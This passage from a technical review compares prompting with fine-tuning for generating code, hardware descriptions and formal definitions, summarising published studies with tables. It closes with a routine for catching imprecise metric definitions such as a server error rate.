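Lampinen and colleagues also tried adding a line of reasoning to the training outputs, such as a note that the input is an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric one. With eight training examples, this improved the fine-tuned model when the line came before the answer, but not when it came after. With four examples, the benefit was smaller. Wei and colleagues had also found that reasoning in prompts helped only when it came before the answer. A program wrote the lines added to the training outputs, so they were always accurate. Lines written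 by a language model didn't produce the same gain, although Lampinen and colleagues hadn't refined the prompt for writing them. These results give the monitoring team a reason to keep its hand-written reasoning in the training file and to place it before the function.

#### A rule learned from thousands of examples

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. One training example might show only that a function returned 6 for the input 19. They then asked the model to define each function in Python, which it had never done in training. It could define most of the simpler ones, such as dividing by 3 and rounding down, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. Fine-tuning did better than putting examples in the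 prompt on all five tasks of this general kind.

The conditions strongly favoured fine-tuning. The prompt contained at most 200 examples, while about 5,000 of the 96,000 training examples were relevant to any one question about a function. Treutlein and colleagues also didn't let the prompted model write out its reasoning, and they had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do. More examples might not have helped, since going from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. Written reasoning might have helped, because the model could propose a rule and check it against each pair. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model a rule that no single example states, but it used thousands of examples rather than 20.

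### Similar scores, different mistakes

Prompting and fine-tuning can fail on different inputs even when they are equally accurate. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each labeled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line separates the two labels when the pairs are plotted on a grid. Both methods received the same examples in the same order, up to 200 for each label. Their accuracy on all 10,000 possible pairs was similar and improved at a similar speed.

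The prompted and fine-tuned models made different kinds of mistakes. The prompted model tended to give a new pair the label of an example that shared one of its numbers, especially when it had seen few examples. A similar mistake would be copying the client error rate because the request also contains the word "error". The prompted model also tended to label pairs by which number was larger, even when the true dividing line was at a different angle. The fine-tuned model had biases too, but it favoured that comparison less.

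The order of the examples could override the numbers in a new pair. When the two labels strictly alternated in the prompt, the model continued the alternation and gave every new pair the same label in all ten trials. A pattern that repeated only after eight examples had little or no effect. The monitoring team should therefore avoid a prompt that alternates between counts and rates, because the model might choose the kind of function from its position in the sequence.

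Confavreux and colleagues also looked at the models' internal representations. Fine-tuning made the representations of inputs with the same label very similar, while prompting preserved more of their differences. LoRA reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The lost detail might explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise poorly from few examples, but the evidence is only a correlation. The task was also choosing between two labels, which is much simpler than writing a function.

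### What a definition and its code require

Learning a grammar means recognising which sequences are likely, and fine-tuning trains a model to do that, but it doesn't necessarily train the model to use a fact in a new way. For example, training on a sentence that gives a celebrity's name and then a description makes the description more probable after the name, but doesn't necessarily make the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it in either direction. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between Ghosh and colleagues' results and those of Lampinen and colleagues.

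In the monitoring task, the model must both reproduce patterns and apply stated rules to a new request. The patterns are the order of the definition and function, the labels, and the usual form of a call. The model must apply the rules to choose the status range, the total, and the result for an empty window. Applying the rules matters more here, because models already write valid JavaScript and the most damaging errors are in functions that run but calculate the wrong quantity. In an unfamiliar domain-specific language, the model also has to learn the syntax, which makes fine-tuning more attractive.

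In Lampinen and colleagues' main tests, the fine-tuned model had to answer from its parameters alone. The monitoring team's fine-tuned model gets the specification in its input, so it can read the rules there and needs to learn only how to apply them. Comparisons on real libraries can show more directly than those on invented grammars or celebrities whether 20 examples are enough to learn this.

The team can test the two abilities separately. The prompt "Share of requests with status 200 to 299" mostly requires the model to put new numbers into a familiar pattern. For "Share of requests that did not fail on the server's side", the model has to work out that the range is 100 to 499, which isn't in any of the examples.

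## What comparisons on specialised code show

Microsoft runs a service that turns requests such as "Send me an email with the weather forecast every day" into automated workflows. Its researchers have published three papers that compare prompting and fine-tuning on this task. The workflow language borrows its syntax from JavaScript and writes each action as a function call, so the task resembles the monitoring team's problem, but with about 700 functions instead of one.

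### Microsoft's workflow language

In *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation*, Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on 67,000 pairs of requests and workflows. They compared it with GPT-4, which received 20 retrieved examples in each prompt. The workflows came from real users, but GPT-4 wrote the requests based on them.

GPT-4's prompts also contained descriptions of functions and their parameters. To choose the functions, the researchers either took those in the retrieved examples or searched for ones similar to the request. The table shows GPT-4's results on 1,000 test requests minus those of the fine-tuned Codex. The last three columns are in percentage points, and lower is better.

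| Descriptions in GPT-4's prompt | Similarity | Parse failures | Invented functions | Invented parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions in the examples | 0 | −5.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Functions similar to the request | −0.01 | −1.4 | +1.2 | +6.8 |
| Both | 0 | −2.7 | +0.9 | +2.0 |

With descriptions of the functions in the examples, GPT-4 matched Codex on similarity and made fewer syntax errors, but it invented slightly more names. The abstract gives different figures, which roughly match the bottom row. It reports that GPT-4 was 2 points better on syntax, 1 point worse on invented functions and 2 points worse on invented parameters.

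Part of GPT-4's performance came from documentation. Adding the descriptions cut the share of workflows with invented parameters by 19 percentage points when the prompt had five examples, and by 7.6 points when it had 20. The effect was probably smaller with 20 because the additional examples already showed many of the parameters.

*Plan with Code*, Bassamzadeh and Methani's second paper, repeats this table and adds results for the ten functions held out of the training data. On requests involving these functions, GPT-4 given both kinds of description had a similarity 7 points higher than a retrained Codex. Its rate of invented functions was 2.0 points lower according to the table, or 1.5 according to the text. However, its rate of parse failures was 12.2 points higher, and its rate of workflows with invented parameters was 13.1 points higher.

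A workflow that doesn't parse gets a similarity of zero, so GPT-4's other workflows must have been considerably closer to the reference than Codex's. Bassamzadeh and Methani attribute the syntax errors to a lack of relevant examples, because the prompt described the new functions but could only include examples of other functions. A team that adds a function to its library should therefore add both a description and an example of it to the prompt.

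Nair and colleagues later fine-tuned several smaller models on 68,000 pairs to replace GPT-4 in the same service. This time GPT-4 received only five retrieved examples:

| Model | Method | Similarity | Parse failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompting | 0.70 | 2.1% |
| Codex | Fine-tuning | 0.70 | 3.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuning | 0.71 | 2.6% |

The Mistral and GPT-4o-mini versions in this table also had retrieved examples in their prompts. On 1,000 requests, Mistral and GPT-4 differ by three parse failures. Codex had improved since the first paper, where its parse-failure rate must have been at least 5.3%, because GPT-4's was 5.3 points lower. An advantage of a few points can therefore depend on how well the researchers trained the other model.

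The difference in speed was much clearer. In a deployment test, Mistral took a median of 1.3 seconds to produce a workflow and GPT-4 took 13.0. The slowest tenth of requests took more than 2.35 seconds with Mistral and more than 22.5 with GPT-4. Nair and colleagues attribute GPT-4's delays to retrieval and long prompts, but they didn't measure these separately from model size and hardware. They ran Mistral on eight A100 processors, configured for fast responses. One such installation handled about 70 requests a minute without failures, though the median time rose to 3.4 seconds at that load.

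This gave Microsoft a good reason to switch to the smaller model. But Nair and colleagues report no results for a fine-tuned GPT-4 or for Mistral with prompting alone, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

### Small models and Python libraries

Freire and colleagues did apply both methods to the same models, StarCoder-1B and DeepSeekCoder-1.3B. They tested general Python, the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the image-processing library OpenCV. GPT-4o wrote about 20,000 exercises with solutions for each, at a total cost of about $374. The researchers used these exercises to fine-tune the models with LoRA and as a source of examples for prompts. Each cell below shows Pass@1 followed by similarity, both in percent:

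| Model and method | General Python | scikit-learn | OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, no examples | 16.0 / 73.6 | 13.2 / 62.8 | 0.0 / 79.4 |
| StarCoder, three fixed | 14.6 / 75.8 | 3.9 / 68.0 | 10.0 / 81.1 |
| StarCoder, three retrieved | 14.0 / 80.9 | 4.6 / 74.5 | 0.0 / 87.6 |
| StarCoder, fine-tuned | 18.3 / 87.1 | 20.4 / 77.5 | 20.0 / 87.1 |
| DeepSeekCoder, no examples | 30.5 / 84.2 | 32.9 / 73.2 | 20.0 / 85.9 |
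| DeepSeekCoder, three fixed | 39.0 / 82.2 | 28.9 / 74.5 | 0.0 / 86.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder, three retrieved | 39.6 / 85.6 | 29.6 / 78.5 | 20.0 / 88.2 |
| DeepSeekCoder, fine-tuned | 38.4 / 88.2 | 33.9 / 81.9 | 50.0 / 90.9 |

Adding three fixed examples to the prompt cut the number of scikit-learn tasks that StarCoder solved from 20 to 6 out of 152. Its similarity to GPT-4o's solutions rose, probably because the examples came from the same collection as those solutions. The model may have picked up GPT-4o's style. Freire and colleagues suggest that retrieved examples can also lead a model to add unnecessary operations.

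Fine-tuning raised StarCoder's scikit-learn score to 31 tasks, but DeepSeekCoder gained only one or two tasks. In general Python, all three methods improved DeepSeekCoder by about the same amount, from 50 of 164 problems solved to between 63 and 65.

The largest gains, on OpenCV, are the least reliable because that test has only ten tasks. DeepSeekCoder rose from 20% to 50% by solving five tasks instead of two. Even if those five included the original two, the results would differ on only three tasks, and with two equally good methods, all three would favour the same method 25% of the time.

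Fine-tuning also used far more data, about 20,000 exercises compared with three in each prompt. The experiment shows that small models can learn a library's conventions from a large synthetic collection, but it doesn't test whether 20 examples would be enough.

### Hardware description

*VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompts for generating Verilog on 18 models. The tasks came from VerilogEval, which runs each generated circuit in a simulator, and VeriThoughts, which checks whether the circuit is logically equivalent to a reference circuit. Five of the prompts included the same three worked examples.

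The effect of the examples varied widely with the model and the rest of the prompt. The table shows Pass@1 on VeriThoughts in percent, with the score without examples before the arrow and the score with examples after it. The structured prompt asked for the output in named fields.

| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9 → 7.0 | 65.8 → 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 → 16.0 | 48.8 → 48.1 |
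| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.9 → 69.1 | 53.6 → 56.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 93.6 → 93.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0 → 95.6 | 95.5 → 95.5 |

With the plain prompt, the examples hurt the two smallest models badly and helped the other three. With the structured prompt, the examples made almost no difference to Claude or Gemini and no longer reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Much of the examples' effect may therefore have been on output format, as in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tests.

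Collini and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned for Verilog, including two called VeriThoughts that were trained on verified circuits with written reasoning. The next table compares the fine-tuned models, given the plain prompt without examples, with untuned models of the same size. For the untuned Qwen models, it gives the highest Pass@1 from any of the ten prompts, which slightly favours prompting.

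| Model | VeriThoughts tasks | VerilogEval tasks |
|---|---|---|
| VeriThoughts-7B, fine-tuned | 76.4 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best prompt | 48.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, best prompt | 65.4 | 36.9 |
| VeriThoughts-14B, fine-tuned | 74.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, best prompt | 69.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, best prompt | 75.5 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompt | 89.0 | 90.7 |

At 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model beat both untuned models on both sets of tasks. At 14 billion, at least one untuned model beat the fine-tuned model on each set. Gemini 3 Flash, without fine-tuning or examples, solved more than twice as many VerilogEval tasks as either fine-tuned model.

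Collini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is still essential for production-quality circuits. Their scores support this only for teams that must run a small model themselves, for example to keep their designs confidential. The researchers advise teams that can send their designs to an outside service to use a large commercial model and improve the prompt.

The fine-tuned models were also much more sensitive to the prompt. On the VeriThoughts tasks, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 76.4% with the plain prompt, 43.3% with the structured one and 23.8% when the structured prompt also asked for reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 61.5%, 64.9% and 62.5% with the same three prompts. Collini and colleagues think that the fine-tuned model had learned to answer in one rigid format and lost some of its ability to follow other instructions. This gives the monitoring team another reason to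 keep its prompts in the layout of the training file, and to test any later change to them as carefully as it would test a new model.

### Other languages and smaller training sets

Prompting also has uneven effects across languages. In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 18 domain-specific languages, including Verilog and Structured Text, a language for programming industrial controllers. With a basic prompt, 31.4% of the outputs had valid syntax, but only 11.6% did what the task required. Adding language-specific instructions and a few examples raised the share of correct outputs by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Results improved in 12 languages and got worse in six. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the examples and instructions sometimes conflicted with the required output format or with what the model had already learned.

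Documentation and feedback helped more in the five languages studied more closely. Retrieving documentation or examples for each request raised the share of correct outputs by 8.0 percentage points. Letting the model repair its first answer using feedback from the evaluator raised it by 3.8 points, and combining retrieval with repair raised it by 16.3. A team can get the combined gain only if it has automatic checks that produce useful feedback. Some individual results are uncertain because the samples were small. Structured Text had only 31 tasks, so each one changes its score by 3.2 points.

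Several studies have fine-tuned models on fewer than 1,000 examples. *LIMIT* (2026) used 796 to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write SQL, which raised its accuracy on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, by 8.3 points to 65.4%. *LIMIT* selected the examples for quality, and dropping the criterion for well-written SQL lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. The 8.3-point gain is over the model before fine-tuning, not over the model prompted with some of the same examples.

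Fine-tuning may add little when a model already does well with examples in the prompt. In *LLMSQL* (2025), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B answered about 78% of the database questions correctly when given five examples. Fine-tuning it with LoRA barely changed that score. But the experiment used the same learning rate, 0.00004, for every model, which may have been too low for LoRA. The paper notes that the shared settings may not have suited every model.

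*Text2World* (2025) tested models on PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Fine-tuning on 601 synthetic examples brought Llama-3.1-70B to about the level of GPT-4o-mini and helped it more than it helped the 8-billion-parameter version. As in the Verilog tests, the benefit of examples in the prompt depended on the model. Two carefully chosen examples improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by more than 20% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's.

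### Separating the method from everything else

Trad and Chehab (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, tested both methods on the same commercial model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and found a large advantage for prompting with retrieved examples. The task was to identify which of four types of security flaw a piece of code contained. The model's F1 score was 36 without examples, 74 with 20 retrieved examples and 59 after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples.

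Much of the advantage probably came from having very similar examples to retrieve. Copying the labels of the most similar example gave exactly the right set of flaws 41.8% of the time, while Gemini reached 48.6% with ten retrieved examples and 38.9% with ten random ones. A team with only 20 examples will rarely have one that similar. The fine-tuning used Google's default settings. CodeBERT, a smaller model the researchers trained themselves, scored 91, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning is unsuitable for the task.

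These are the main differences between the comparisons that used both methods:

| Study | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Examples in each prompt | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassamzadeh and Methani | GPT-4 | Codex | 20, retrieved | 67,000 |
| Nair and colleagues | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B and others | 5, retrieved | 68,000 |
| Freire and colleagues | StarCoder-1B, DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | The same | 3 | About 20,000 |
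| *Text2World* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and others | Llama-3.1, 8B and 70B | 2 | 601 |
| Trad and Chehab | Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same | 20, retrieved | 2,000 |

Microsoft's service is faster partly because it uses a smaller model, which fine-tuning made accurate enough to use. Freire and colleagues' experiment used the same model for both methods, so model size can't explain why fine-tuning did better on scikit-learn. But the amount of data changed along with the method. GPT-4's success with unseen functions depended on documentation that the retrained Codex apparently didn't have. Adding the same documentation to Codex's training inputs and later prompts would have made the comparison fairer.

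None of these comparisons tested fine-tuning against prompting with the same model and the same hand-written set of 10 to 100 examples. Training sets in this field are usually far larger. For Verilog, *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025) lists sets of 5,000 to about 1 million examples. In the closest case, Nair and colleagues' customer experiment, adding 12 examples to 68,000 others changed almost nothing, but that is weak evidence of what training on 12 examples alone would do. Joel and colleagues found no standard evaluation method in the 111 papers they reviewed, so results are also hard to combine across languages.

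Evidence on leading commercial models is also limited. Collini and colleagues tested the strongest models in these studies, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but only by prompting, and newer versions have since replaced both. Zhou and colleagues left such models out because of their cost and because a provider can change them between tests. Both studies also used languages with public documentation, which a leading model has probably seen in training, so the small effect of examples on Claude and Gemini in Verilog may not carry over to a private library.

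## How imprecise definitions arise and how to catch them

Vague definitions such as "the proportion of requests that go wrong" are easy to miss. Fixed criteria help to catch them, and so does working through a calculation to see whether the definition allows more than one answer.

### What a precise definition must do

The traditional way to define something is to name a general class it belongs to, then the feature that distinguishes it from the rest of that class. For the monitoring team's error rate, the class is shares of completed requests in a time window. The distinguishing feature is that the counted requests returned status 500 to 599. The definition must also meet these conditions:

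- It includes every case and no others. "Status 500" leaves out 503, and "status 400 or above" lets in 404.
- It isn't circular. "The rate at which errors occur" repeats the term it should explain.
- It uses only terms that the specification defines or that every reader understands in the same way. "Unsuccessful" is neither.

A definition can be precise and still be wrong. For example, "the share of completed requests that returned status 400 to 499" leaves little room for interpretation, but it would be a wrong definition of "server error rate" because it describes the client error rate.

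Suppose that a window contains 200 requests. Four never complete, 6 return status 500 to 599, 10 return 400 to 499, and the other 180 return lower statuses. "The share of requests that fail" could mean any of these:

| What counts as failing | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Status 500 to 599 | 196 completed requests | 6/196 ≈ 0.031 |
| Status 500 to 599 | All 200 requests | 6/200 = 0.03 |
| Status 500 to 599, or never completed | All 200 requests | 10/200 = 0.05 |
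| Status 400 to 599 | All 200 requests | 16/200 = 0.08 |
| Status 400 to 599, or never completed | All 200 requests | 20/200 = 0.10 |

Only the first row follows the specification, and the value in the last row is more than three times as high. Any function the model bases on a wrong reading will repeat the mistake.

The request is already vague, because "error rate" doesn't specify which row the colleague wants. People use "error" and "fail" in all these senses, so a model has probably seen all of them in training. A sentence that fits every sense is a likely continuation unless the prompt or the fine-tuning favours one of them.

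Song, Chen and Schmidt (2026), in *GenOM*, turned some of these criteria into a score. They had models define concepts from biomedical ontologies, which are formal catalogues of a field's concepts and the relations between them. For each concept, a program found the concept with the most similar name in the same ontology. GPT-5-mini then rated each definition from 1 to 5 for correctness, and from 1 to 5 for how well it told the two concepts apart. A penalty applied to definitions that mostly repeated the concept's name:

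```
overlap = words in both name and definition / words in either
score   = (correctness + distinctiveness) / 10
          − max(0, overlap − 0.5)
```

One model defined "middle cerebral artery infarction" as "Infarction of the middle cerebral artery". The overlap is 1 when words such as "of" and "the" are ignored, so the definition loses 0.5 points.

The penalty catches only literal repetition. It misses "the proportion of unsuccessful requests" as a definition of "error rate" because the two share no words, although "unsuccessful" explains no more than "error" does. Comparing a definition with the most similar concept is more useful to the monitoring team. It shows that "requests that go wrong" is an imprecise definition of the error rate, because it describes the client error rate equally well.

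### What examples in the prompt improve

*Towards Automated Lexicography* (Ide, Nohejl and colleagues, 2026) measured how a few examples affect the definitions a model writes. Four models wrote entries for 250 Japanese words in a dictionary for learners. One prompt contained only instructions and style rules, while the other added five randomly chosen examples. GPT-5.5 scored the entries on four criteria from 0 to 100, using reference definitions that a professional lexicographer had reviewed. Its overall scores agreed with human scores slightly more closely than the humans agreed with one another.

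In the table, the score before each arrow is without examples, and the score after it is with five examples. Precision is the share of the listed meanings that are real, recall is the share of the reference meanings that the entry covers, and specificity measures whether the listed meanings differ from one another.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Style rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 → 92.1 | 95.5 → 93.5 | 92.0 → 93.3 | 78.3 → 95.2 |
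| GPT-5.5 | 85.0 → 87.4 | 98.6 → 98.4 | 84.8 → 86.2 | 93.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.7 → 87.5 | 86.4 → 78.3 | 65.6 → 78.2 | 80.6 → 95.6 |
| Swallow-70B | 74.5 → 66.1 | 66.4 → 59.2 | 63.2 → 81.6 | 71.7 → 92.7 |

The average of the four scores rose for every model, and Claude scored at least 92.1 on each criterion. But nearly all of Claude's gain came from following the style rules more closely. Both prompts stated those rules, so the examples helped the models apply them better than the rules alone did. Recall fell in all four models, though barely in GPT-5.5. The examples had fewer than two meanings per word on average, which may have led the models to list fewer meanings.

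Even the best combination sometimes invented a meaning. Claude's entry for the Japanese word for "big" included "not worrying about small things", which isn't a modern sense of the word. Ide and colleagues suspect that the model confused it with the word for "broad" and recommend human review.

They also restricted definitions to about 16,000 common words, a rule similar to allowing only defined terms. A program checked for words outside the list and prompted the model to rewrite the definition without them, one word at a time. This raised the share of compliant definitions from 91.4% to 98.9% and hardly changed the quality scores. Such rewrites can still lose detail, as when a definition of cloth replaced "weaving" threads with "combining" them.

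Asking for reasoning may cause a different kind of error. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Definition Extraction with TaxoMatic*, Spinde, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Sonnet find definitions of media bias in 113 research articles. Reviewing the results by hand, they found that instruction-only prompts tended to produce definitions that were too broad, while chain-of-thought prompts tended to produce incomplete ones. They suggest that the model lost information during the step-by-step reasoning.

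This is weak evidence about writing definitions, because TaxoMatic extracts them from existing text, its chain-of-thought prompt contained no worked examples, and Spinde and colleagues don't report how often each error occurred. Average similarity to the human-extracted definitions was also nearly the same with chain of thought (0.51) as without it (0.53). Still, the monitoring team can easily check for the same fault. If the reasoning includes the rule that an empty window gives null, the definition should include it too.

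### What fine-tuning improves

Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, tested whether fine-tuned models write definitions that fit an existing body of terms. They trained Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on the 2023 releases of the Disease Ontology and Uberon, an anatomy ontology, using more than 9,000 definitions from each for training and validation. The main tests used concepts that were added or first defined in later releases. Another test used 973 anatomical concepts that were involved in strict logical rules and that they had kept out of the training data.

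Their checking procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes a definition from the concept's name and the names and definitions of its parent classes.
2. A model lists the definition's claims as pairs of a relation and an object, such as "part of" and the name of a body part.
3. A program looks up every relation and object in the ontology. If any is missing, or the list is unreadable, the definition fails. The model can then rewrite it up to five times, with a description of the problem.
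4. A reasoner, a program that derives the consequences of logical rules, checks the remaining claims against the rest of the ontology. It reports a concept that nothing could satisfy, for instance one that belongs to two classes with no members in common.

The next table compares the original models with the fine-tuned ones before any rewriting. Word overlap measures similarity to the curated definition, from 0 to 1. The last column is the share of definitions that failed the lookup in step 3.

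| Test concepts | Model | Word overlap | Failed lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 diseases, 2024 | Qwen | 0.28 → 0.59 | 67.0% → 1.6% |
| 188 diseases, 2024 | Llama | 0.31 → 0.58 | 69.7% → 0.5% |
| 96 anatomical, 2024 | Qwen | 0.43 → 0.43 | 22.9% → 5.2% |
| 96 anatomical, 2024 | Llama | 0.41 → 0.48 | 17.7% → 21.9% |
| 973 with strict rules | Qwen | 0.31 → 0.42 | 52.3% → 40.3% |
| 973 with strict rules | Llama | 0.32 → 0.41 | 31.0% → 28.5% |

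For diseases, fine-tuning brought the definitions much closer to the curated ones and almost eliminated failed lookups. For anatomy, the two measures often diverged. Llama's word overlap improved on the 2024 concepts while its failure rate rose, and Qwen's failure rate fell while its overlap stayed the same. Measuring only text similarity would have missed both changes in failure rate.

The original models wrote definitions without examples, so the table doesn't compare few-shot prompting with fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues made that comparison only for listing claims in step 2, where prompting with five examples did much worse than LoRA fine-tuning. For the 2024 diseases, Qwen's F1 score for matching the ontology's own claims was 13 out of 100 with prompting and 72 after fine-tuning. On the concepts with strict rules, it rose only from 8 to 19. The fine-tuned versions had thousands of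 training examples, and apparently they were also given different definitions than the prompted versions.

This also makes the failure rates harder to interpret, since a definition can fail because the sentence is wrong or because the model listed its claims badly. Some of the improvement for diseases probably came from the fine-tuned extractor, which had learned the names the ontology uses.

Rewriting after a failed lookup sometimes worked as well as fine-tuning. On the concepts with strict rules, it cut the original Qwen model's failure rate from 52.3% to 2.5%, close to the fine-tuned model's 2.4% after rewriting. But a model still has to find a real name after a lookup shows that its first choice doesn't exist, and on the 2024 diseases the original model still failed 37.8% of the time after rewriting.

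A definition can pass the lookup and still be wrong. In an example from the paper, a fluent definition names the pterygoid bone instead of the sphenoid bone, and the lookup will succeed if the ontology has entries for both. The reasoner catches such mistakes only when they contradict a rule. It found 28 contradictions among 950 definitions from the fine-tuned Qwen model and 4 among 949 from the original, so fine-tuning didn't prevent them. A repair step later reduced the 28 to 4, but it changed only the list of claims, not the sentences.

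### What formal language reveals

Translating a definition into a formal language forces the writer to state details that ordinary prose can leave out. *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested models on translating machine learning definitions into Isabelle/HOL, a language for mathematics that a program can check. Without examples, GPT-4o produced valid code for 5 of 46 definitions from Wikipedia. The errors included invalid syntax, undefined names and mismatched types, such as a number where a true-or-false value is required.

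Many of the undefined names existed in a library that GPT-4o had failed to load. When Zhang and colleagues loaded the right libraries, the number of valid translations rose to 16. The share of translations with undefined names fell from 50% to 17%, but syntax and type errors became more common, probably because the undefined names had been hiding them.

Putting the relevant library definitions in the prompt didn't help. Nine translations were valid, even with the right libraries loaded afterwards. This seems to contradict Microsoft's workflow experiments, where function descriptions reduced invented parameters. But Zhang and colleagues' prompt also told the model to assume only the basic library was available, which may have caused some of the drop. Error messages helped more. When GPT-4o could revise its first attempt, 18 translations were valid with the right libraries loaded, and detailed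 error messages raised this to 20.

A valid translation can still leave out part of the definition. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that one item beats another, based on a positive score for each. GPT-4o translated it as a function of two real numbers:

```
bradley_terry p_i p_j = p_i / (p_i + p_j)
```

The checker accepts this code when the right library is loaded, but the code doesn't require positive scores or mention probability. For scores of 3 and −1, it returns 1.5, which can't be a probability.

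In *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), two experts examined 100 mathematical statements that models had translated into Lean 4, another formal language. They found three kinds of misreading: misunderstanding the problem, adding or omitting a concept, and adding or omitting a condition. They also found three kinds of mistranslation: choosing the wrong formal object, getting the types wrong, and changing the logical structure, such as reducing "if and only if" to one direction.

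The monitoring team could make the same mistake when defining the result for an empty window. Under the definition "The result is null if no request completed", the team can't conclude from a null result that no request completed, because a function that also returned null whenever the library was offline would fit the definition. "The result is null if and only if no request completed" rules this out.

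Wu and colleagues test for such errors by comparing each translation with a reference that people have written or reviewed. A program tries to prove each from the other. A one-directional version of an "if and only if" statement will usually pass only one of these tests. The method can reject a correct translation if the program fails to find a proof.

They used this test to compare their own further-trained models with other specialised models and with general-purpose ones. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that passed:

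| Model | FormalMATH-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun-Formalizer-32B, specialised | 40.5 | 26.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, specialised | 35.1 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI o3-pro, general-purpose | 22.6 | 24.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude 4 with reasoning, general-purpose | 20.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

The specialised models had their largest advantage on FormalMATH-Lite, which closely resembles StepFun-Formalizer's training data. The general-purpose models did better on CombiBench, where the problems often describe complicated real situations.

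In one problem, doughnuts cost $7.49 a dozen and someone needs at least 550. Kimina's version correctly required a multiple of 12 but priced each doughnut at $7.49, which would make the bill $4,134.48 instead of $344.54. Claude's version represented the problem correctly but called a function that doesn't exist in Lean 4.

Training on written reasoning helped StepFun-Formalizer, but only if the reasoning stayed on the task. Without written reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter version's score on ProverBench fell from 25.1% to 21.8%. Reasoning directly from Claude 4 gave the same 21.8%, and Wu and colleagues observed that Claude often used it to solve the problem instead of translating it. Their own reasoning examples restate the problem, identify its logical structure and match each concept to a formal object. The monitoring team's reasoning lines are similar when each one settles a single part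 of the definition.

### Which errors to expect from each method

These studies suggest that a prompt with only an instruction is most likely to give a definition that is too broad. Examples make the form more consistent but can also narrow what the definition covers. With chain of thought, the model may list the conditions correctly and then leave one out of the definition. A fine-tuned model is more likely to use the house terms, so its mistakes can be harder to spot. It may use a real term that doesn't belong, or misread a request that differs from its training examples.

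These are expectations rather than measured rates. None of the studies compared few-shot chain-of-thought prompting with fine-tuning for writing definitions, using the same model and examples. Ide and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model, and Feng and colleagues didn't give their definition writer any examples. The translation studies started from definitions or problems that people had written carefully. The fine-tuned models learned from thousands of examples, so it's unclear which of these errors 20 examples would prevent.

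### A checking routine

The team can use the same checks whichever method produced the definition:

1. Check the terms. List the words that the specification defines, such as "completed", "status" and "window", and have a program flag words such as "fail", "error" and "unsuccessful". A flagged word is acceptable only if the definition goes on to explain it.

2. Write down rival readings and find a window that separates them. The 200 requests above barely distinguish a total of 196 from a total of 200. Take 100 requests instead, of which 20 never complete, 8 return status 500 to 599 and 24 return 400 to 499. The five readings in the table now give 0.10, 0.08, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.52.

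3. Try boundary cases. The team's checks for code already cover the ends of the status range and the empty window, and the definition should give the same answers there. A request that starts in one window and completes in the next reveals a gap in the team's own definition. "Completed requests in the time window" doesn't say which window it belongs to, so the team needs to find out how `count` treats it and add the rule to the specification.

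4. Look for counterexamples in both directions. Find a case that the definition includes but shouldn't, then one that it should include but doesn't. The most similar quantity is a good place to start. If the definition also fits the client error rate, it is too broad.

5. Have someone apply the definition without seeing the request. Give a colleague the sentence and the 100 requests from step 2, and ask for the number. If two colleagues get different answers, rewrite the sentence even if one of them is right.

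A model can help with the last step by restating what a definition or function means, so that someone can compare the restatement with the original request. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used this method to check mathematical problems that models had translated into Lean 4. Of the translations, 92.4% had valid syntax, but only 32.7% also passed every model's comparison of the restated meaning with the original. A program then tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement, which removed a few more, including one it refuted by testing the number 7. Human experts still rejected 28% of what was left, so agreement between models wasn't enough.

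For simple quantities, the team can make part of the check exact by fixing the form of the sentence:

> The value is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of completed requests in the time window that returned status [first] to [last], or null if and only if no request completed.

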